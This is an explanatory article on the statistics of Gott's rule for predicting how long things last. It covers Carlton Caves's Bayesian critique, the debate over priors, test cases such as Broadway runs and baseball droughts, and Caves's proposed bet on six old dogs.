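# Carlton Caves's Bayesian critique of Gott's rule for predicting how long things last

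## Gott's rule and the dispute over it

Gott's rule is a formula for estimating how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in *Nature* in 1993. He has since applied it to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union, New York plays, Oxford University, the human spaceflight programme and the human species. Its only input is the thing's age, so a user needs no knowledge of politics, engineering or biology to apply it. Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, has argued in two papers that the usual reasoning behind the rule is mistaken. Physicists, statisticians and philosophers have since addressed the question.

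### The delta-t argument

Gott thought of his rule on holiday in the summer of 1969, between Harvard and graduate school, when he visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would stand. The Wall was then eight years old. As he recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he had not come to watch the Wall go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its existence. This gave him a 50 per cent chance of being there during the middle two quarters of the Wall's lifetime. At the start of that period, a quarter of the Wall's life would have passed, so its future would be three times as long as its past, or 24 years. At the end, three quarters would have passed, so its future would be a third as long as its past, or 2⅔ years. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24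 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

The general version uses three quantities: the thing's present age, t_p; its future duration, t_f, which is how much longer it will last; and its total duration, T, which is the sum of the two. Gott starts from what he calls the Copernican principle, which in its temporal form assumes that there is nothing special about the time at which you observe the thing. He takes this to mean that you are equally likely to observe it at any point between its beginning and its end, so t_p is uniformly distributed between 0 and T.

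The rest is algebra, and Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, sets it out in a few lines. Take any fraction X between 0 and 1. If t_p is uniform, the probability that t_p is at most X·T is simply X. But whenever the age is at most a fraction X of the total, the total is at least t_p/X, and the future duration is at least (1/X − 1)·t_p. Write Y for 1/X − 1, which makes X equal to 1/(1 + Y), and the result is Gott's rule:

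P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p) = 1/(1 + Y)

Gott calls this derivation the delta-t argument, after physicists' shorthand for an interval of time. With Y = 1, the rule gives anything an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. With Y = ⅓ the probability is ¾, and with Y = 3 it is ¼. The difference, ½, is the probability that the future duration is between one third and three times the present age, which was the Berlin forecast.

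In most of his published predictions Gott uses 95 per cent confidence instead of 50, because he regards that as the scientific standard. The limits on the remaining lifetime then become 1/39 and 39 times the present age. The chance of lasting at least another 1/39 of the present age is 39/40, the chance of lasting at least another 39 times is 1/40, and the difference is 38/40, or 95 per cent. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) repeats the best-known application, which is to *Homo sapiens*. The species is about 200,000 years old, so with 95 per cent confidence it has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left.

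| At least this multiple of the present age still to come | Probability | Berlin Wall in 1969 (8 years old) | Human species (200,000 years old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | 2½ months | 5,100 years |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2⅔ years | 67,000 years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years | 200,000 years |
| 3 | 25% | 24 years | 600,000 years |
| 39 | 2.5% | 312 years | 7.8 million years |

The probabilities in the second column are the same for everything. Under the rule, a thing has one chance in ten of lasting at least another nine times its present age and one in a hundred of lasting at least another ninety-nine times. The probabilities fall off so slowly that the average future duration is infinite.

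Gott excludes some cases because of the timing of the observation. He would not use the formula at a friend's wedding to forecast the marriage, since a guest is there to see it begin. He also would not apply it to the universe as a whole, because intelligent observers arrived only long after the Big Bang and so see only part of its history. He wrote that the formula is most useful where no actuarial data exist, and that statistics on people who have died give better predictions of a human lifetime. Yet his derivation does not take into account what is known about how long such things usually last, and his critics objected to this.

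### Priors, posteriors and a washing machine

Their objection comes from Bayesian probability, in which a probability measures how strongly someone should believe something given the information they have. Suppose you buy a new washing machine. From reviews and friends' experience, you give it a 20 per cent chance of lasting four years, a 50 per cent chance of lasting ten and a 30 per cent chance of lasting sixteen. Those figures are your prior, the probabilities you hold before the observation. If something could last any length of time, the prior is a smooth curve instead of three numbers. Caves writes this curve as w(T), the probability density for each total duration T.

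The survival probability, Q(T), is the prior probability that the thing lasts at least a time T. For the washing machine, Q(6 years) is 80 per cent, because a ten-year machine and a sixteen-year machine both last at least six years.

The machine still works after six years. Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising your probabilities to take account of this. You multiply each prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing what you saw if that possibility were true, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. A four-year machine could not still be running, so its likelihood is 0. The other two would certainly be running, so theirs is 1. That leaves 50 and 30 per cent, and dividing each by their total, 80 per cent, gives posterior probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The total is the survival probability at six years.

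### The exchange in *Nature*

Gott's 1993 article does not mention prior probabilities or updating, as the philosophers Monton and Kierland point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, a partial defence of Gott. In 1994 *Nature* printed several responses along with a reply from Gott; Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, lists letters by Buch, Goodman and Mackay. Buch's letter shaped the later debate.

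In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) recounts Buch's objection that the delta-t argument is not a Bayesian inference. The argument assumes that if a thing lasts T years in all, you are equally likely to find it at any age up to T, and from this it draws a conclusion about the total duration given the present age. That step requires Bayes's theorem, and therefore a prior, which Gott had not supplied. Buch also gave a counterexample. An atom that decays exponentially has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has already survived, but under Gott's rule an older atom would have a longer expected wait.

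Buch then worked out what a Bayesian would have to assume in order to end up with Gott's rule. The derivation has two inputs:

- The present age is uniform between 0 and T, so that any particular age t_p has probability density 1/T if the thing lasts at least that long, and zero otherwise. This is Gott's own premise, now serving as the likelihood.
- The prior is w(T) = 1/T. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys prior, after Harold Jeffreys. It gives the range from one to ten years the same weight as the range from ten to a hundred or from a hundred to a thousand, and its form stays the same when the unit of time changes from years to minutes.

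Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 1/T² for every total duration T of at least t_p, and zero for anything shorter. Rescaling this to a total of one gives the posterior density, t_p/T². The probability that T is at least (1 + Y)·t_p is the area under this curve from that point onward, which is 1/(1 + Y). This is Gott's rule, derived as a forecast that starts from a known age.

A long duration has a lower likelihood here than a short one, because a thing that lasts a thousand years spends only a small part of its existence around the age of eight. In the washing machine example, every duration long enough to fit the observation had a likelihood of 1. Gott illustrates the calculation with a puzzle of Jeffreys's. A traveller changes trains in a foreign town of unknown size, where the trams are numbered from 1 upward, and the first tram he sees is number 100. The puzzle is to estimate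 how many trams the town has. With a prior of 1/n for n trams, and a likelihood of 1/n for meeting number 100 in any town with at least that many, there is a 50 per cent chance of 200 trams or more and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 or more. The same calculation with years in place of trams gives Gott's rule.

Buch meant the derivation as a criticism. The area under the curve 1/T is infinite, so the Jeffreys prior cannot be rescaled to a total of one, and he concluded that a rule that depends on it is unreasonable. Gott accepted the derivation but rejected this conclusion, replying that the posterior can be rescaled to a total of one even though the prior cannot. Caves agrees with him on this point. Gott also defended 1/T as "the appropriate vague Bayesian prior" for someone who starts with no idea of the size of the quantity, a phrase Monton and Kierland quote from his reply.

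Gott agreed that his method does not apply to an atom that decays exponentially with a known decay constant. It applies when the constant is unknown and has a Jeffreys prior. Averaging over the constant then produces the 1/T prior for the total duration. In this case the atom's age matters, because an old atom is some evidence of slow decay.

Gott's rule has had two derivations since 1994. Gott has continued to present the delta-t argument as the main one, but Caves says most other contributors to the literature prefer the Bayesian version. Caves rejects both, the Bayesian one because he thinks its two inputs should not be combined.

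### Caves's two papers

Caves learned of the rule from *How to Predict Everything*, an article by the science writer Timothy Ferris in *The New Yorker* of 12 July 1999. In it, Gott explained his method using the Berlin Wall, the running times of New York shows and the future of humanity as examples. Caves had begun his career on the theory of gravitational-wave detection, then moved through quantum optics to quantum information science. In all these fields he was interested in how quantum mechanics limits what we can measure and know, and he came to the foundations of probability through that question. He is a thoroughgoing Bayesian, who holds that probabilities are always a measure of credible belief given what one knows, and never physical properties of things.

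Someone with that view would be suspicious of a forecast that stays the same whatever else one knows. Caves accepted that whether humans may last no longer than other species is a legitimate subject for debate. He objected to replacing the gathering and weighing of evidence with a universal statistical rule, saying, "That has to be wrong." Monton and Kierland consider this an uncharitable reading, since Gott meant his argument for cases where such evidence is missing. Both sides can find some support in Gott's 1997 article. In it he recommended the formula for things without actuarial data, but he also invited readers to try it on their relationships, their employers and their countries, about which most of them knew a good deal.

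Caves looked up Gott's papers, wrote a mathematical rebuttal and posted it in late 1999. *Contemporary Physics* published it in 2000. In it, Caves offered to bet Gott on the survival of six old dogs, but Gott declined. *The New York Times* covered the dispute in February 2000 in Glanz's *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*. Gott told Glanz that his formula may be the best estimate available "in cases where your prior information is weak", and gave the duration of intelligent species as an example. Caves did not know that Bostrom had made some of the same criticisms in 1997. Bostrom had argued that Gott leaves out the prior and overlooks how much more likely one is to find a long-lasting thing in progress than a short-lived one. He credits Caves with reaching both points independently.

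In April 2000 Caves sent a shorter paper to *Nature*, where the rule had first appeared. The journal rejected it immediately on the ground that it had already printed enough technical comment on Gott's article. Caves did not post the manuscript as a preprint, probably out of pique, he later wrote, and then forgot about it. He returned to it in 2008, when a sabbatical at the University of Queensland gave him time. A *New York Times* column on space colonies had shown him that Gott's predictions still fascinated people, and a conversation with B. J. Brewer of the University of Sydney led him to think that readers would welcome a simpler explanation. Caves had also concluded from the papers citing his first one that readers had not understood its argument. The 2008 preprint therefore makes the case mainly with diagrams, discusses Buch's derivation at more length and reports what happened to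 the dogs.

Caves argues that both usual derivations of Gott's rule, one from a random observation time and the other from Bayesian reasoning with the Jeffreys prior, are flawed and do not justify predicting a thing's future from its age. He does not call the rule itself false, but he would use it only for things with no identifiable time scale. A time scale here is a characteristic length of time, such as a dog's normal lifespan, that bears on when a thing is likely to end.

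## Why a random observation time does not justify the rule

### The missing prior

Caves finds two errors in the delta-t argument and credits Buch with identifying the first. Gott moves from a statement about the age t_p given the total duration T to one about T given t_p, without the prior that this step requires. The error is easy to miss because an age of at most X·T is the same thing as a total duration of at least t_p/X, so the step looks like a rearrangement of one inequality. But the uncertain quantity has changed from t_p to T.

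Caves gives an example in which the total duration T is known in advance. Kidnappers lock you in a room and tell you that they will start a timer at some point in the next 24 hours, and that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes later. They drug you, and you wake to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives you a probability of ⅔ of living at least another 10 minutes and ⅓ of living at least another 40, but you have exactly 10 minutes left. If the timer had no display, you could reasonably think yourself equally likely to be at any point in the 30 minutes, and there would be an even chance that more time lay ahead than behind. That reasoning no longer applies once you can read the display.

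Gott repaired the first error when he accepted Buch's derivation, which supplies the Jeffreys prior, but the second error remains.

### What you learn from finding a thing in progress

Gott assumes that t_p is uniform between 0 and T, which presupposes that the thing exists when you look. If you look at a random time, you will most likely be too early or too late. The Berlin Wall stood for 28 years, so someone who visited the city in a randomly chosen year of the past thousand would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. The chance would have been ten times as high if the wall had stood for 280 years. Finding that something exists at a random time is therefore evidence that it lasts a long time.

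To work out how strong this evidence is, Caves assumes that the thing is equally likely to start at any moment within a very long interval, Δ, and that w(T) is the same whenever it starts. These assumptions are his version of the temporal Copernican principle, under which you could shift the thing's whole history earlier or later without changing anything you know about it. The calculation has three steps.

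1. A thing that lasts T years is in progress when you look if it started within the previous T years, which has probability T/Δ. The average of this over the prior is T̄/Δ, where T̄ is the mean duration. By Bayes's theorem, once you know the thing is in progress, its total duration has density T·w(T)/T̄.
2. You then learn its age. Among things in progress that last T years in all, every age up to T is equally likely, so the likelihood of any particular age t_p is 1/T. This is Gott's premise, and here it is correct. Multiplying by it gives w(T)/T̄ for every T of at least t_p, because the factor T from the first step cancels the factor 1/T from the second.
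3. The area under this curve from t_p onward is Q(t_p)/T̄. Dividing by it gives the posterior, w(T)/Q(t_p), for T ≥ t_p, and zero for anything shorter.

This is the same result as in the washing machine example, which didn't mention random observation times. Knowing the age rules out durations shorter than the age and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The probability of lasting at least another Y·t_p is Q((1 + Y)·t_p)/Q(t_p), which depends entirely on the prior.

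Buch's derivation includes the factor 1/T but not T, so it combines a likelihood that is right for things in progress with a prior for things in general. Caves also rejects the derivation for a less technical reason. Your prior already contains your judgement of what to expect if the thing reaches the age t_p, so learning only that it has reached that age gives you no reason to change your mind.

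Radioactive decay provides a check because its prior is known. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) considers someone who finds a nucleus in a laboratory and manages to trace its past. The nucleus's total lifetime should follow the usual exponential curve beyond its present age. Including the factor T gives this curve, while omitting it leaves an extra 1/T that makes early decay too likely. Olum follows Buch in calling the factor T the "anthropic factor" and credits Buch's letter with both objections to Gott, though Caves credits it only with the first.

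### The plane of past and future

The 2008 paper makes the same argument with a diagram. Caves imagines a large population of things of the same kind that start at random times. He plots each one as a point, with its present age, t_p, on the horizontal axis and its future duration, t_f, on the vertical axis. Things that have not yet begun have a negative t_p and lie in a wedge on the left. Things that are already over have a negative t_f and lie in a wedge at the lower right. Things in progress have positive values of both and fill the quadrant between the wedges.

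All the things with a given total duration T lie on one diagonal line, since t_p and t_f add up to T, and they are spread evenly along it. The part of the diagonal inside the quadrant has a length proportional to T, which gives the factor T. For every T, a fraction 1/(1 + Y) of the diagonal lies above the line from the origin with slope Y, so the same fraction of all the things in the quadrant lies above it too. Gott's rule therefore holds, for every prior, when a thing is in progress and you do not know its age.

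Learning the age, however, restricts you to the vertical line through that value of t_p, where the density is w(t_p + t_f). How much of the probability on that line lies above the sloping line depends on the shape of w. The even spread along the diagonals does not affect this, because a vertical line crosses each diagonal only once. Caves grants that Gott's reasoning about the middle two quarters of the Wall's existence would have been sound if he had not known in 1969 when it went up. But without an age to multiply, Gott could not have made a forecast in years.

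### A thing that lasts 10 or 100 years

Suppose that things of a certain kind last either 10 or 100 years, that you consider the two durations equally likely beforehand, and that you come across one aged 4. In the Buch–Gott method, the likelihood of that age is 1/10 for the short duration and 1/100 for the long one, so the odds become ten to one in favour of the short duration, which gives it a probability of 10/11. In Caves's method, you first update on finding the thing in progress, which moves the odds to ten to one in favour of the long duration. Its age then moves them back, leaving each duration with a probability of ½.

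Suppose that ten things that last 10 years and ten that last 100 years begin every year. At any moment, 100 of the short-lived things and 1,000 of the long-lived ones are running, so an observation at a random time is ten times as likely to find a long-lived one. But of the things that began four years ago, ten are of each kind and all are still running, so a thing known to be four years old is equally likely to be either kind.

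The forecasts differ too. A thing aged 4 is certain to last at least another 4 years, since even the short duration is 10. Gott's rule gives this a probability of ½. Yet the same population obeys the rule perfectly when the ages are unknown:

| Age of the thing you find | Proportion of all things in progress | Probability that it lasts at least as long again |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 1/11 | 1 |
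| 5 to 10 years | 1/11 | ½ |
| 10 to 50 years | 4/11 | 1 |
| 50 to 100 years | 5/11 | 0 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the middle column, is exactly ½. In this population, ½ is the right probability for a thing of known age only if that age is between 5 and 10 years. At all other ages the true probability is 0 or 1, and ½ is the weighted average of those probabilities.

### The scale-free prior

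Gott's rule can be a correct forecast from a known age only if the prior makes Q((1 + Y)·t_p)/Q(t_p) equal to 1/(1 + Y) for every age and every Y. The survival probability Q(T) must then halve when T doubles and fall to a third when T triples, so it is proportional to 1/T. The prior density w(T) is the rate at which Q falls, so it is proportional to 1/T². Caves calls this density the scale-free prior. The death rate, w(T)/Q(T), is then 1/T, so something 100 years old has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in the next year, and something 10 years old has about a 9 per cent chance.

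The scale-free prior, 1/T², differs from the Jeffreys prior, 1/T. It gives the range from 10 to 100 years a tenth of the weight of the range from 1 to 10, where the Jeffreys prior weights them equally. Both come from the idea that no unit of time is special. You get the Jeffreys prior by requiring that your information about T before any observation stay the same when you rescale T. You get the scale-free prior by requiring that your information stay the same when you rescale the thing's past and future together, given that you already know it is in progress. Rescaling both by a factor α divides their joint density by α², so w(αT) must equal w(T)/α², and only 1/T² satisfies this.

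If w(T) is the Jeffreys prior, 1/T, Caves's formula gives neither Gott's rule nor any other forecast. The area under 1/T beyond any age is infinite, so the curve that remains after ruling out shorter durations cannot be rescaled to an area of one. *How to Select Observers* (2020) tests this by imposing a longest possible duration and then raising it. If the limit is a million times the present age, the probability of lasting as long again is 95 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as the limit rises. With 1/T² as the prior, it approaches Gott's value of 50 per cent.

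The scale-free prior raises a difficulty for Caves's own derivation. Its mean duration is infinite, because T multiplied by 1/T² is 1/T, and the area under that curve is infinite. The 2000 paper assumes a finite mean, T̄, which requires w(T) to fall faster than 1/T², so the derivation does not quite cover the one prior that yields Gott's rule. This gap is harmless because T̄ divides both the density for T in the first step and the area in the third, so it cancels once you know the age. You can also cut the prior off at some enormous duration, which makes the mean finite and hardly changes the forecasts for much younger things.

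Another way to derive the scale-free prior, 1/T², is to assume that a thing has a constant but unknown death rate, treat all rates as equally likely, and average over them. In his reply to Buch, Gott instead gave the unknown rate a Jeffreys prior, which produces 1/T. The version with equally likely rates is closely related to Laplace's rule of succession, by which something that has happened in all of n trials has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) rejects Gott's arguments but finds one of his conclusions plausible, and shows that that conclusion is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule.

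### Monton and Kierland's replies

Monton and Kierland offer three replies to what they call the Caves–Olum objection. The first is that Gott's prior could describe the things of a kind that exist now, rather than all those that ever exist. The factor T would then already be part of the prior, and multiplying by it again would count it twice.

The 10-or-100-year example shows that this is algebraically correct. Suppose the even odds describe things now in progress, with 1,000 of each sort. Then 100 short-lived things must begin each year for every 10 long-lived ones. Of those aged 4, 100 are short-lived and 10 are long-lived, so the Buch–Gott answer of 10/11 is correct. Caves's method gives the same figure, because his w(T) describes things as they begin, and in this population 10/11 of the things that begin are short-lived. Likewise, a Jeffreys prior for things in progress is the same assumption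 as a scale-free prior for things in general. The 2008 paper itself notes this equivalence.

People still disagree about when anyone is entitled to such a prior. Monton and Kierland rely on a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that the Jeffreys prior is the only one whose predictions do not depend on the date or the unit of time. They apply it to a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two, one that has been shooting for minutes and one for years. It seems reasonable to them that the visitor should make the same forecast for both, with "minutes" in one and "years" in the other. Caves would agree about a visitor that ignorant, since his own derivation of 1/T² starts from nearly the same premise. Olum doubts that anyone is in that position. Gott suggested cutting the Jeffreys prior off at 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. On that prior, the chance that a newly built Berlin Wall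 would last between one year and 100,000 years is one in a million. Even Monton and Kierland concede that Jaynes's justification does not typically apply in practice.

In another of Monton and Kierland's geyser cases, you know that all geysers shoot either for an hour or for many years, but not which. Your tour bus passes one that started a few minutes ago. Monton and Kierland take this as evidence that geysers shoot for an hour, because an age of a few minutes is much less surprising if geysers stop within the hour. But if the bus could equally well have passed the geyser while it was dormant, the chance of passing it a few minutes after it started is the same on both hypotheses, so you learn nothing about which is true. Their conclusion follows only if the bus was bound to pass a working geyser.

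Monton and Kierland's second reply is that cases of this kind exist. The factor T depends on the assumption that things of the relevant kind are spread randomly through time, and you may know otherwise. In the extreme case, all of them exist now, and no correction is necessary. In another case, which they take from Bostrom, you could not have made your observation before the thing began or after it ended. They call both examples somewhat far-fetched, though *How to Select Observers* argues that the second describes everyone's relation to the world they were born into. Monton and Kierland say that, more realistically, the correction might be some complicated function of T that does not cancel exactly. This is true, but it is a poor defence of the delta-t argument, because that argument also starts from the premise that the time of observation is random, and giving up that premise means giving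 up Gott's reason for the rule.

The third reply concerns the other factor, 1/T, which assumes that you are equally likely to meet a thing at any stage of its life. If some stages are likelier than others, the cancellation fails only if your chance of meeting the thing at a given age depends on how long it will last. Suppose a play draws its biggest audiences in its first month, however long it runs. This raises your chance of seeing it in that month by the same factor for short and long runs, so the factor drops out and the odds stay the same. The odds would shift if crowds came for an announced final week, because your chance of being there would then depend on when the run ends.

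Monton and Kierland draw a broader conclusion from the last two replies, that a greater age can indicate a longer future even where Gott's formula fails. Caves's formula already allows for this. In the population of 10-year and 100-year things, one aged 4 has an expected future of 51 years, while one aged 12 has 88 years left because its age rules out the short duration.

### Two plays at once

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) raises a different objection, which does not depend on any view about priors, in *Against the Copernicans*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber. Suppose play A has been running for 100 weeks and play B for 10. Both plays have then been running together for 10 weeks, so Gott's rule gives B an even chance of running for another 10 weeks, and gives the pair the same chance. But if B is just as likely to survive as A and B together, then A is certain to be running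 if B is. The same holds for any two plays and any period, so the rule implies that the older one cannot close first. Weatherson calls this absurd.

Readers replied in the comments that he should not have applied the rule to the pair. If the two plays are independent, the chance that both survive is the product of their separate chances. The rule gives 10/11 for A and 1/2 for B, so the chance for the pair should be 5/11. One reader, gus, pointed out that the prior for a combination cannot have the same form as the priors for its parts, and that the rule is meant for something you know nothing else about.

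Weatherson answered that the rule would then apply to nothing. If knowing how the pair is related to its parts disqualifies the pair, it should disqualify the parts too, since any running thing is half of some pair. Gus objected that the relation is not symmetrical, because if both plays are running then A is running, but A can be running without both running.

In Caves's analysis, the contradiction disappears because the rule no longer applies to everything in progress. The rule follows from a scale-free prior, and someone who holds that prior for each of two independent plays cannot also hold it for the pair. If both plays opened on the same night, the pair has a death rate of 2/T, and the chance that both last as long again is ¼. A forecaster could instead use the scale-free prior for the pair, but would then need different priors for the individual plays. To choose between these options,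 the forecaster has to know something about plays besides their ages.

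## Time scales, track records and the bet on six dogs

### An atom, a birthday and a timer

We often know a time scale for a thing as well as its age. In his 2000 paper, Caves tries Gott's rule on three cases with an obvious time scale, following his own advice to students to test any solution on problems whose answers they already know.

Suppose that atoms of a certain kind stay in an excited state for 20 minutes on average before they decay, and you learn that one of them entered that state 15 minutes ago. Under Gott's rule, it has a 20 per cent chance of lasting at least another hour. The correct figure is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, the same as for an atom that became excited a moment ago. The two methods nearly agree over the next 15 minutes, at 50 and 47 per cent, but diverge over longer periods. Gott's 95 per cent interval ends at 9¾ hours, so under his rule the atom has a one in 40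 chance of lasting longer than that, when the real chance is about one in five trillion.

In another example, you knock at the wrong house and interrupt a woman's fiftieth birthday party. The rule gives her an even chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150. Caves remarks that few people would want to bet on her survival at those odds. Yet the 95 per cent interval, which runs from 1.28 to 1,950 more years, looks harmless because it covers any reasonable guess. Similarly, when the kidnappers' 30-minute timer shows 20 minutes elapsed, the interval runs from 31 seconds to 13 hours. It contains the correct answer of 10 minutes, but the rule also gives you an even chance of living another 20.

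### Death rates and the journal *Nature*

The death rate, λ(T), helps to explain these errors. A thing's chance of surviving from its present age to some later age depends only on the death rates at the ages in between:

P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p) = exp(−∫ λ(T) dT), with T running from t_p to (1 + Y)·t_p

With the scale-free prior's death rate of 1/T, the integral is the natural logarithm of 1 + Y, which gives Gott's rule. This death rate halves whenever the age doubles. The atom's death rate is constant at 5 per cent a minute, and the timer's is zero until the thirtieth minute, when the end is certain. An adult's death rate rises with age, but under the rule the woman's would fall from 2 per cent a year at 50 to 1 per cent a year at 100. Monton and Kierland accept that human ages are evidence against Gott's rule, because past infancy, the older you are, the less time you can expect to have left.

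The error is harder to see with a scientific journal, because few people have a settled view of how a journal's death rate changes with age. *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and the rule gave it an even chance of another 123 years. Caves suggests that a new periodical can fail quickly in several ways, but that an established one faces a time scale of roughly a human lifetime, since its managers and loyal readers change over that period. He first models this with a constant death rate of one in 60 per year. That may be too pessimistic, because it treats a long record of success as no evidence of future success. He therefore offers a family of models:

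λ(T) = (1/T)·(T/τ)^β, with τ = 60 years

Setting β to 0 gives Gott's rule, and setting it to 1 gives a constant death rate. With β at ½, the death rate falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule.

| Further years of publication after 1993 | Gott's rule (β = 0) | Intermediate model (β = ½) | Constant rate (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (to 2026) | 79% | 70% | 58% |
| 123 | 50% | 30.5% | 12.9% |
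| 492 | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 1,107 | 10% | 0.2% | one in 100 million |

Caves did not fit either of his models to data, and he says the particular values are not important. The table shows how strongly a long-range forecast depends on the assumed time scale, but not which column is right. *Nature* is still publishing, which favours Gott's rule over the constant rate, though only by odds of about 1.4 to 1. Caves thinks an established journal's balance sheet and subscription trend are better guides to its future than its age combined with any prior.

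Statisticians and social scientists already estimate death rates with methods called survival analysis. John Q (2007), in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, a reply to Weatherson on Crooked Timber, gives the example of labour economists, who estimate how long unemployment lasts from the unfinished spells of people now out of work. You could do the same for New York plays by choosing a family of curves, making an assumption about how often new plays open, and fitting the curves to the data. For one-off cases, he argues that even a little prior information should count for more than a single age. For instance, the space agencies had missions scheduled years ahead, so a very early end to human spaceflight was much less likely than Gott's rule implied.

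### Forecasts that came true

Gott has defended the rule by pointing to its record. On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article, he looked up the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker* and found out how long each had been running. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within the 95 per cent limits. The MetaFilter discussion thread *Please remember to return your library books before then* (2017) quotes a press report that the number had reached 42 by 2016.

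The best-known of these shows is *Cats*, which had then been running for 3,885 days. Gott's interval for its remaining run was 100 days to 415 years. According to CBS News' *Cats Closes*, the musical ended on 10 September 2000 after 7,485 performances. That was 2,663 days after the forecast and well inside the interval. But the upper end of any such interval is 1,521 times the lower end, and Caves objects that anyone could have written down a range that wide without any analysis. He thinks the fairer test is the high probability the rule gives to very long runs. At the end of November 1999 he confirmed that *Cats* was still open and calculated that the rule then gave it a one-in-five chance of running at least another 68.6 years and a one-in-twenty chance of at least another 326. It closed 285 days later, which was also within the rule's updated 95 per cent interval of May 2000 to the 2660s.

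Caves lists several time scales that such a forecast leaves out, including the wait for the first reviews, the time a producer will support a losing show, and the decade or more over which tastes change and almost the whole company turns over. The long-running off-Broadway play *Perfect Crime*, which was already six years old in May 1993, marked its thirty-ninth anniversary in April 2026, according to BroadwayWorld's *PERFECT CRIME Celebrates 39th Anniversary Off-Broadway* (2026). Gott's upper limit for a play of that age in 1993 is about 2231, so nobody now alive is likely to see the play outlast it.

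In 1996 Gott told the journalist James Glanz that, with 95 per cent confidence, the Chicago White Sox would next win baseball's World Series between 1999 and 5077. They had last won in 1917. They won again in 2005, and Gott counts this as a success. Caves points out that under the rule they had only a 10 per cent chance of winning by then, whereas they would have had a 26 per cent chance if each of the 30 teams were equally likely to win every year. In 2008 Caves made the same comparison for the Chicago Cubs, who had not won since 1908. Under the rule they had an even chance of waiting at least another 99 years, compared with 3.5 per cent if all teams had equal chances. The Cubs won in 2016.

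The plays are a weak test for another reason. Gott took every show running on a particular day, regardless of age. In Caves's analysis the rule should hold across such a sample whatever the true death rates are, so both men would expect a success rate near 95 per cent. One MetaFilter commenter made a similar point, calling it "the opposite of surprising" that a formula designed to be right 95 per cent of the time had been. A test that could distinguish the two positions would sort the shows by age and check whether half of the youngest and half of the oldest ran for at least as long again as they already had, but Gott reports the success rate for all ages together.

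He does the same for the 313 heads of state and government in power on that day. The formula had been right for 295 and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55 per cent, with one case undecided. He also quotes stronger evidence from a study of 2,256 leaders by Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle, who found that time already spent in power predicted further time in power better than any other variable they examined. This suggests that a leader's risk of losing office falls over time, as Gott's rule requires, but not that it falls as 1/T.

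### Six dogs

Caves wanted a bet to test the rule's probabilities for long futures. He chose dogs because people betting on plays or human lives might not live to see the bet settled. In October and December 1999 he emailed the faculty, staff and graduate students in his department to ask about their pets. On 21 December he deposited in his personnel file a notarized list of 24 dogs, giving each dog's name, date of birth, breed and caretaker. Six were more than ten years old. In the *Contemporary Physics* paper he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice the age it had been on 3 December 1999. He gave odds of 2 to 1, so Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that reached that age and lose $1,000 for each that didn't.

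Under Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Gott's expected gain per dog was therefore half of $2,000 minus half of $1,000, which is $500, or $3,000 for all six. The 2008 paper gives this figure. The version Caves published in 2000 gives $6,000, which is Gott's expected winnings before subtracting his expected losses. Gott would break even if two dogs reached twice their age, and lose money overall only if one or none did. This happens in 7 of the 64 equally likely combinations of outcomes, so his chance of a net loss was 11 per cent.

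That last figure assumes that the six dogs' fates are independent. Someone who had no idea how long dogs live should expect their fates to be linked, because all six would depend on the same unknown life span. The expected gain would still be $3,000, but the chance of a net loss would be higher, reaching ½ if all six dogs were certain to have the same outcome.

Gott turned the offer down. "I don't do bets," he told Physics World (*Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet*, 2000), adding that this one was biased against his theory. Caves replied that the refusal proved Gott did not believe his own predictions about the dogs. The refusal doesn't prove this, because people decline bets for many reasons, and someone who knew nothing about dogs would be wise to refuse a bet from the person who had picked them.

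In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the caretakers and learned that all six dogs had died. None can have reached twice its December 1999 age, because each was over ten then and would have had to live until at least December 2009. Caves would have won every bet and gained $6,000. Under Gott's rule, the chance that all six would die so soon was less than 1 per cent, if their fates were independent.

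Gott's more substantial reply was that the rule applies to a dog picked at random from the list, or equivalently to all 24. He expected his 95 per cent formula to be right for about 95 per cent of them. When he checked with Caves in April 2000, all 24 were alive and had passed their lower limits. Only two puppies, Brandy and Koko, had any chance of living beyond 39 times their original age, so he predicted that the formula would be right for between 92 and 100 per cent of the dogs. He would not apply it to the oldest or youngest dogs alone, because they are "special by definition".

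This reply can be tested on a simple case in which every dog lives exactly 12 years and births are spread evenly over time. A dog picked at random has a ½ chance of being under six, and so of reaching twice its age. The 95 per cent interval fails only for dogs in the first or last 3.6 months of life, so it is right for 95 per cent of dogs. Gott's predictions are therefore correct for the sample as a whole. But once a dog's age is known, its chance of reaching twice that age is either 1, as for a four-year-old, or 0, as for an eleven-year-old.

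Gott's reply is therefore correct about dogs in general, but his published forecasts all concern particular things whose ages he knows. He also says the formula should work for your own dog because it is unlikely to be special, but you probably know your dog's age. If it is 14, the rule gives it an even chance of reaching 28, though the record lifespan Gott cites for a dog is 29.4 years.

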